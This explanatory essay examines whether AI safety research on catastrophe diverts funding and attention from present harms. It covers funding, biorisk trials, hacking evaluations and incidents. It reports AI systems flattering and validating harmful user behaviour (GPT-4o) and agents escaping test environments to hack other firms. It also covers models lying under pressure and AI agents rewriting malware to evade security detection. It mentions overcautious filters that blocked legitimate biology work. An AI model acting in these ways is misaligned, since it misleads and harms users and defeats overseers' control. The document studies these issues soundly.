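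### How much safety research is about catastrophe

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found mainly ordinary engineering. Few were about extinction, although critics often write as if most AI safety research were, and some safety researchers encourage that impression. The largest of the review's eight groups covered "noise and outliers", meaning systems that fail when their data are messy or unusual, such as a program that misreads a blurred photograph. The extinction papers were in the smallest group, along with theoretical work on machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, puts the papers explicitly about extinction at "a very small fraction" of the total and says roughly two-thirds of the 383 proposed or tested a concrete fix.

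If that is typical, much of what people count as safety research would also help with present harms. For example, a medical program that still works on poor scans is safer for patients today, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic papers for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This search was bound to find a lot of engineering papers, because engineers call almost any system robust if it copes with bad data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also followed up references from 11 influential papers, but they left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction do much of their writing. They also excluded papers limited to a single narrow application, which could remove a study of pathogens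 as easily as a study of hiring software.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later expanded their sample for a 2026 paper on joint work. They added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which made the collection more than four times as large. Badly specified systems, a category that covers poor design choices and unreliable benchmarks, replaced noise and outliers as the largest category. The expanded sample also included papers on weapons, but these were grouped with papers on robots and self-driving cars, so even the larger count doesn't isolate work on catastrophe.

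Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared these 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. The totals are almost equal only because of which venues they searched. They also measured how similar the titles and abstracts were in meaning, and found that safety papers have become more like ethics papers over the years. We'd expect the opposite if fear of catastrophe were moving safety research further away from present harms. They warn, however, that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. The comparison would also miss researchers who gave up studying bias, because they would stop appearing at the ethics conferences.

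### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched more widely for their study, which found few links between AI safety and AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that matched a keyword but weren't about either subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

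The ethics and safety totals are roughly equal, which seems to count against the view that safety has taken over the field. But the totals depend heavily on the choice of conferences. The two ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the papers. If all of those were pure ethics papers, leaving them out would cut the ethics total to 1,610, little more than half the safety total. On the other hand, Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and company reports, which probably lowered the safety total. Their safety keywords also included "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "testing", so a paper could count as safety without having anything to do with catastrophe.

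The study's main finding is that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same category. It presents this as evidence of a deep split, but its own figures suggest a milder one. The network included only people with at least two papers, and 51% of them had work that matched both sets of keywords, so by this measure about half the core researchers are on neither side.

They also counted the steps between researchers through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels had been assigned at random. The gap is real, but most of it comes from safety researchers being unusually well connected among themselves (23.6%). Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so at that distance they were slightly closer to safety researchers than to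 one another.

The finding that a few people connect the two fields is also weaker than it sounds. Most scientific networks depend on a few very well-connected people, and this one would have done so even without a divide between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but they would have been on 53% if the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random.

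This evidence does not show whether safety research has taken anything from ethics research. If anything, a wide gap between the fields would count slightly against the diversion claim, because it would suggest that few established researchers had moved from one to the other. But co-author counts would not show whether new students had been diverted. Someone who starts a doctorate on alignment in 2026 might have chosen fairness if the jobs and grants had been there.

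### Money and staff

Public funding for AI testing has grown quickly from almost nothing. In October 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for that financial year and planned £60 million a year until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the department's latest annual report (DSIT, 2026). A year after setting those budgets, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). If spread over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the institute's budget by two-thirds, to £100 million a year.

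The American equivalent started much smaller. In March 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest private funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. By contrast, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, formed a coalition called Humanity AI to fund work on AI's effects on areas such as democracy, education and jobs.

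| Who | Money or staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year | October 2025, DSIT |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | A further £120m | October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff | July 2026, DSIT |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Up to $10m | March 2024, US Congress |
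| Coefficient Giving | About $40m planned for one round of technical safety grants | February 2025, its own announcement |
| Humanity AI | $500m over five years | October 2025, its own announcement |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully added together. The Coefficient Giving figure covers a single round of grants and understates its spending on AI. Humanity AI's $500 million is a pledge, and much of it will go to areas such as education and culture that have little to do with testing models for bias. Still, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, more than the £60 million (about $80 million) that Britain had planned to spend on its institute. In November 2023, ten foundations, several of them now in Humanity AI, pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, without specifying a time period. Pledges for this work therefore grew while catastrophic risk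 was in the news, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the diversion claim.

Funding may still be divided unfairly between the two sides. The Algorithmic Justice League's $1.33 million from Ford has to last three years, while the AI Security Institute, at £60 million a year, would spend the same amount in about six days. An organisation as small as the League can't run trials with hundreds of people or hire a team of engineers to study a model's internals. It is reasonable to complain about how little it gets, whatever the cause.

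### A small share and a diverted share

Suppose that work on present harms and work on catastrophe each get $10 million one year, and five years later present harms get $15 million and catastrophe gets $60 million. The share for present harms has fallen from 50% to 20%, although the amount has risen by half. To know whether concern about catastrophe diverted any money from present harms, we'd have to know how much work on present harms would have got if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

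The same spending figures could mean that talk of catastrophe reduced funding for work on present harms, increased it or had no effect. If that work would have received $15 million without such talk, nothing was diverted. If it would have received $20 million, it lost $5 million, a tenth of the increase for catastrophe. If it would have received $12 million, it gained $3 million, perhaps because the talk made foundations keener to fund anything to do with AI.

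Nobody can observe where a funder's AI money would otherwise have gone, but the funder's other grants often allow a decent guess. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. If its staff stopped worrying about AI, the money would be much more likely to help children at risk of malaria than people rejected by biased hiring software. Its AI grants may well divert money from present suffering, as MacAskill's concession about longtermism would suggest, but most of that suffering has nothing to do with AI.

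Britain's new money is similar. The £120 million for the institute is part of a package of around £600 million, described in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), and the biggest part of the package is for biosecurity. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. The announcement came after months of growing concern about AI safety, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Without that fear, most of the £600 million would probably have gone to some other government priority, and audits of hiring software were not an obvious candidate. (OpenAI and Anthropic are also offering up to £200 million of free use of their models, which nobody could have spent on a fairness researcher's salary.)

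Diversion of staff is more plausible than diversion of money, because good testers are scarce. If ten of the AI Security Institute's technical staff had come from fairness teams, that would be a serious loss to a small field, even if new money funded their salaries entirely. Research grants could have the same effect. The institute has more than £15 million for grants, and a university laboratory that is short of money may drop a project on bias to apply for one. A simple check would be whether laboratories that won these grants later published less about bias than those that narrowly missed out.

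How much funding research on present harms loses also depends on the size of the budget being cut. UK Research and Innovation, which funds much of the research in British universities, has a budget of £9.2 billion for 2026/27. If the government had found the institute's £60 million by cutting everything in that budget by the same proportion, a hypothetical £10 million programme on algorithmic bias would have lost about £65,000, roughly the cost of employing one researcher for a year. If the £60 million had instead come from a £200 million budget reserved for research on AI and society, the same programme would have lost £3 million.

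## Controlled tests of the feared capabilities

Whether £60 million a year is too much for Britain to spend on testing advanced models depends partly on how real the dangers are. Critics often call them speculative, which can mean that no model has the ability yet, that nobody has used it to do damage, or that any damage would fall far short of a catastrophe. Controlled tests mostly address the first of these claims. In 2024 a critic could reasonably have called the dangers of biological weapons, hacking and loss of control all speculative, but the evidence now differs a lot between them.

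### The evidence on biology in 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes a careful version of the sceptical case. It was published in 2025 at FAccT, an AI ethics conference. Its 13 authors included academics, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and staff of the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. Reuel also led the audit of developers' social impact reporting.

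They asked whether there is a sound *threat model*, meaning a step-by-step account of how AI would help somebody cause an outbreak, and whether the methods for testing that account are good enough. They looked at two threat models. In one, a chatbot gives a would-be attacker information and helps with planning. In the other, specialised software, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

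On chatbots they found four studies, by Emily Soice and colleagues, the research organisation RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Models might help |
| RAND, 2024 | 45, with varied expertise | Yes | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs, 50 undergraduates | Yes | No significant uplift |
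| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But their study had no comparison group, so their students might have found the same information with a search engine. The RAND and OpenAI studies had comparison groups, but tested only whether people could gather information and make plans. An attacker also has to obtain materials, grow a live pathogen, test it and spread it. Peppin and colleagues cite some estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected a chatbot's answers to any of those later stages.

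They were no more impressed by the specialised software. It made unexpected errors at its normal tasks, good data were scarce, and using it well took expertise that few attackers would have. They knew of no case of anyone misusing it to cause real harm.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and that dismissing it would be irresponsible. That was a fair judgement on GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Their argument is weaker where it relies on results that were not statistically significant. A study of 45 people working in groups could easily miss a large benefit, so it provides little evidence that a model is safe. They mention, but give little weight to, OpenAI's report that its o1 model could help *experts* plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

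### A trial with 153 novices

Peppin and colleagues wanted experiments that came closer to the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

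The participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received training only in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a chatbot. They had five harmless tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid. In the others, they had to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a person completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

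| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells growing | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| Success at a typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

(The interval in the second row is calculated from the counts. The two upper limits of 2.62 match by coincidence.)

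The first row gives the main result, which is consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half. The 95% intervals for the individual completion rates are about 2% to 13% with AI and 3% to 14% without it.

The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

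How much this result should change someone's mind depends on how large an effect they thought AI might have. Suppose that before the trial someone thought it equally likely that AI tripled a novice's odds and that it made no difference. A trial like this one would find nothing significant about 27% of the time if AI tripled the odds and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. Since the trial found nothing significant, that person should lower the chance of a tripling from 50% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95), or roughly 22%. Someone who started with an even split between a doubling and no difference should lower the chance of a doubling only to about 40%.

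The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often, and about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. Among people who attended almost every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, and leaving out people who gave up can bias a comparison.

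The third row is probably the most useful, although Hong and colleagues chose that analysis only after seeing the results. In that analysis, some benefit is likely, with a probability of about 86%, and an increase of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely. This is strong evidence against the prediction by Soice and colleagues, at least for models from mid-2025.

The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Yet the same models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. This is good evidence for critics' claim that such tests don't measure danger, and a reason to be wary of system cards that rely on them.

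### Newer models and trained users

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and got GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial. All of these models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The laboratory was fully equipped and already had the necessary materials, mixed in with irrelevant ones. Participants did the tasks as separate exercises, and the DNA task was simpler than its real equivalent. Someone who completed every task would still be far from able to build a dangerous virus.

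Novices may be the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree can often spot a chatbot's wrong answer and think of the right follow-up question, which a novice often can't do. And if nearly all novices fail because they lack manual skill, a trial can't show how much the model would help people who have that skill.

This matters because there are many such people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have some laboratory training, and that a model is useless to the general public but gives one in 100 of these trained people the knowledge they lack. That would add 10,000 people to the 30,000 in the estimates that Peppin and colleagues cite. Very few people in either group would want to hurt anyone.

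(The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, was one of the trial's three funders and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.)

### How Anthropic classifies its models

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns replacing the rare experts needed to create new ones.

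In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos below CB-2.

The classification is a decision about safeguards and doesn't require proof that anybody could make a weapon. When Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called this a precautionary decision. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, where novices got little or no measurable help with the full sequence. A developer has to choose its safeguards before it releases a model, and Hong and colleagues didn't publish their results until February 2026, so a critic who calls the precaution an overreaction would be judging it by later evidence.

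In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence for that decision. Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on harmless stand-in problems with the model's help. One problem involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated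 how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem.

These are opinions about uplift, with no comparison group working without the model to check them against. The trial with novices is a reason to treat them with caution, because between the second week and the last, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Experts may be better judges, but it isn't safe to assume so.

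Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below the higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have put it above. He expects some future model to make a sudden jump, and doubts this method would catch it in advance. In an outside review of the same decision for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out how much the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for the higher threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Exercises with teams of experts are slow, and Anthropic released three new models between the start of September and mid-November.

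The answer to Peppin and colleagues' second question, about the quality of the methods, is still not very satisfying. The tests are better than in 2024, but the most important decision depends on the judgement of the company that sells the model.

The safeguards also hinder legitimate work today. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much of this work. The filters still block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Biomedical organisations can apply for Anthropic's Mythos models, which have looser restrictions.

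Real cases are no easier to judge. In September Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research and said it had banned accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. But Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company couldn't tell whether the scientists' purposes were legitimate, because work that leads to a vaccine can also help somebody engineer a pathogen. Those cases can't establish that AI has brought anyone closer to a weapon.

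### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. Many people suspected a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

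Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates two skills an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is *exploiting* it, which means working out how to use the flaw to do something the software's owner didn't intend.

The jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some early comparisons found the two models roughly equal, but those comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

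The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of free use, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily checked data-transfer software, and its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

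The British government's AI Security Institute also found a large improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up", especially in simulated attacks with many stages. It completed one simulation, which no other model had ever finished, in three out of ten attempts. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could seriously damage well-defended systems. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who had made a video warning of the danger, put himself at "50/50" on that question.

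The argument about Mythos matters less because attackers were already doing damage with weaker models. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many more, from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a group with apparent links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's tools, AI agents rewrote them until the software no longer detected them. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. None of the attackers used a Mythos or Fable model.

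These accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used, and it chose its most notable cases. It also could not observe how the same attackers would have done without AI. But people whose identity records or card details end up with criminals have suffered a present harm, so a hacking evaluation now tests for something that is already hurting people. None of these cases comes close to mass death, so it is still fair to call that risk "speculative".

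Developers currently rely on safeguards around the model to limit such misuse. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Agents acting on their own

In 2023, testers found that GPT-4 could not copy itself or acquire resources without help. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Reuters and Stanciuc, December 2026) reported that the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic because AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked into other firms' systems.

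This makes it hard to call AI systems crossing their developers' boundaries a purely hypothetical problem. It is much weaker evidence for the larger fear that an AI system will pursue goals of its own and resist every attempt to stop it. An agent can break out of a test because it is trying too hard to finish its assigned task. That is still dangerous, but it calls for different precautions than a system that wants power.

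In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from models with the wrong goals from "very low" to "low".

The other large question about autonomy is whether AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of what the systems can do. One sign Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI, which it did not find when it assessed Opus 5.5. But Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, published shortly before the November release, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objects strongly to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this risk. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above 2. Even a figure above 2 would not be a harm in itself, since much would depend on whether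 testing kept up.

### How each side reads the difference

The record on hacking suggests that a risk described as speculative can soon become real. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, discussed hacking by AI in mostly hypothetical terms in 2025 and described real incidents in 2026. If developers had waited for victims before building hacking tests, they would have started only about a year ago.

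That is a good argument for early testing in general but a weak one for expecting biology to follow the same course. A model can try an attack on a simulated network thousands of times, with immediate feedback on each attempt. Growing cells takes days, and a culture can die for reasons the user never described to the model. The gap between the written tests and the trial with novices suggests that the physical work is a real barrier, and it could remain one for years after AI becomes excellent at hacking.

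Critics can also cite this record in support of their own view. The damage so far has come from spies and criminals using ordinary commercial products, which is closer to what the critics had warned about than to AI turning on humanity. They can accept hacking tests because the harm is now visible and partly countable, which also fits their argument about measurability. They might then ask why Anthropic's September card gave biology more pages than hacking, or why no comparable set of tests covers the military uses of AI that already kill people.

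The best reply is that some harms can't be undone after the first disaster. A company can fix a software flaw after somebody exploits it, and most of its customers will recover, but nobody can recall a pathogen that spreads from person to person. If the first convincing evidence of danger in biology would be an outbreak, it makes sense to test before that evidence exists. This doesn't determine how much a developer should spend on testing, though, and it doesn't make a poor test any better.

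A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, but with current models and people with laboratory training, would narrow the disagreement more than another written test. If the model helped little, the case for strict biology filters would weaken and more scientists could regain access. If it made trained people several times more likely to succeed, critics would struggle to keep calling the ability speculative, even if nobody had yet used it to cause harm.

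## Reports of harm from AI systems in use

Users, journalists and investigators have reported many cases of AI systems hurting people, which are enough to show without a trial that such harm is possible. Critics cite these cases as proof that developers were testing for the wrong things. But a case supports the diversion claim only if a feasible test could have caught the problem and the developer skipped that test because of its work on catastrophic capabilities. It is usually fairly easy to work out what test would have helped, but much harder to find out why nobody ran it.

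Reported cases are also a skewed sample. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, but the count includes only incidents that journalists noticed and someone then entered in a database. A fake nude of a celebrity makes the news, whereas a job applicant rejected by a program may never find out that a program was involved.

### GPT-4o's flattery

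In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began flattering its users. More dangerously, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

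OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many of them probably talked to the updated version. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people it harmed.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". Before a release, it ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, had experienced staff chat with the model, ran safety tests, and tried the model on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release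 process.

Some staff who chatted with the model thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked it. The users' approval was weak evidence, since people tend to like flattery. OpenAI thinks training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings helped cause the problem.

A test was feasible. Researchers at Anthropic had published one in 2023, in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, and the tester counts how often the model agrees. It might not have caught this failure, because a model can reject a wrong answer about chemistry and still praise someone for starving. A test built from conversations like the one about hunger would have been better and not hard to write.

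Testing a model doesn't help much if no result can stop its release. In November 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ran Anthropic's sycophancy test on Grok 4.1. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model gave in 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't, compared with 7% for Grok 4. xAI released the model anyway. The company's safety framework set no limit for sycophancy.

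OpenAI's account gives some support to the critics' diversion claim. The company concedes that its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked, which included hacking and biological weapons. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* contrasts the missing test with the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement". But OpenAI reserved its severe-harm tests for models that might be at the frontier, and it doesn't say whether it ran them on this update, so they may have taken no time from this release.

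Some of the research that might have prevented harm from sycophancy also came from safety researchers worried about much larger harms. In the safety framework it published in August, xAI (2025) treats sycophancy as something that might increase the risk of losing control, presumably because a model that tells people what they want to hear is harder to supervise.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let bad behaviour block a launch. Its system card for GPT-5, in August 2025, reported a sycophancy score about a third of GPT-4o's. In October the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. It kept its tests for biological weapons and hacking, which suggests that there had been room for both. However, in the same month as the bad update, OpenAI had removed persuasion,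 the category closest to this kind of harm, from its safety framework. That removal is hard to explain as a result of too much concern about catastrophe.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In December 2025 xAI's image editor became part of the social network X, where anybody with an account could use it. Within weeks, users were asking Grok to edit pictures of real women and children to show them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok was posting the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

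The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, estimated that the chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 images out of roughly 4.6 million, and judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualised. It thought 101 images in the sample probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging people's ages could matter more.

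AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) supports the Center's findings with a separate count of more than 20,000 images. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them, and people who looked 18 or younger in 2%. The 2% is higher than the Center's 0.5% probably because it includes pictures of minors that were not sexualised. All these figures count images, and nobody knows how many people the images show, since one woman might appear in hundreds. Some of the original photographs may also have already shown somebody in a bikini.

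Six weeks before the flood began, xAI had published a model card with its test results for Grok 4.1. The company put "special emphasis" on biological weapons because it thought they could do the greatest harm. The card mentions a filter for child sexual abuse material but gives no score for it, though it gives scores for the biology and chemistry filters. It covers the chat model and reports no tests of photo editing.

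The revised framework from xAI (2025) is dated 30 December, one day after the Center's study period began. It covers weapons, hacking and loss of control. It focuses particularly on single events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, following the definition of catastrophic risk in a California law. The framework also presents X as a safety advantage, because the company can monitor Grok's public replies there and respond quickly.

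Testing whether Grok would make sexualised images of people without their consent might have taken an afternoon. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes how nine Reuters journalists gave Grok a series of prompts after X announced new restrictions in January. Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when the journalists warned it that the subjects did not consent.

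xAI already had the information that a test would have given it, and didn't act on it. A person who worked on its image generator told the Washington Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, also report that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children and celebrities. In June, a post on X about the problem got more than 27 million views.

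Testing for biological weapons is hard to blame for any of this. For most of 2025, xAI had only two or three people working on preventing major harms, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The largest AI companies tested far more for catastrophe than xAI did, and typically still had strict limits on making and editing images. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. The California television station KEYT reported that he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on the image tool. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December.

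Safety researchers tend to read such cases as evidence that a careless company neglects both kinds of test, and xAI fits that reading very well. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The framework it published the next month allowed it to release a model that lied up to 50% of the time under pressure in a standard test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this limit "comically bad". The two versions of Grok 4.1 scored 49% and 46%. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%, but xAI still released it within about a week of publishing the framework.

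X also had a legal duty to look for present harms, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one of them. Putting present harms first in law did not help here, because X left its riskiest feature out of its assessments.

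The company's later documents show how much difference the scandal made. The last two rows of the table come from xAI's framework (2026) and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026).

| Date | Document | Main risks covered | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Safety framework | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Not among the main risks |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 card | Weapons, hacking, lying, flattery, persuasion | Names a filter for child abuse material, with no score |
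| December 2025 | Safety framework | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Not among the main risks |
| June 2026 | Safety framework | The same, plus harmful manipulation | Not among the main risks |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 card | Weapons, hacking, self-harm, child safety, lying, flattery, bias in contentious debates | Complied with 0.0% of requests in the child-safety test; no test for images of real adults |

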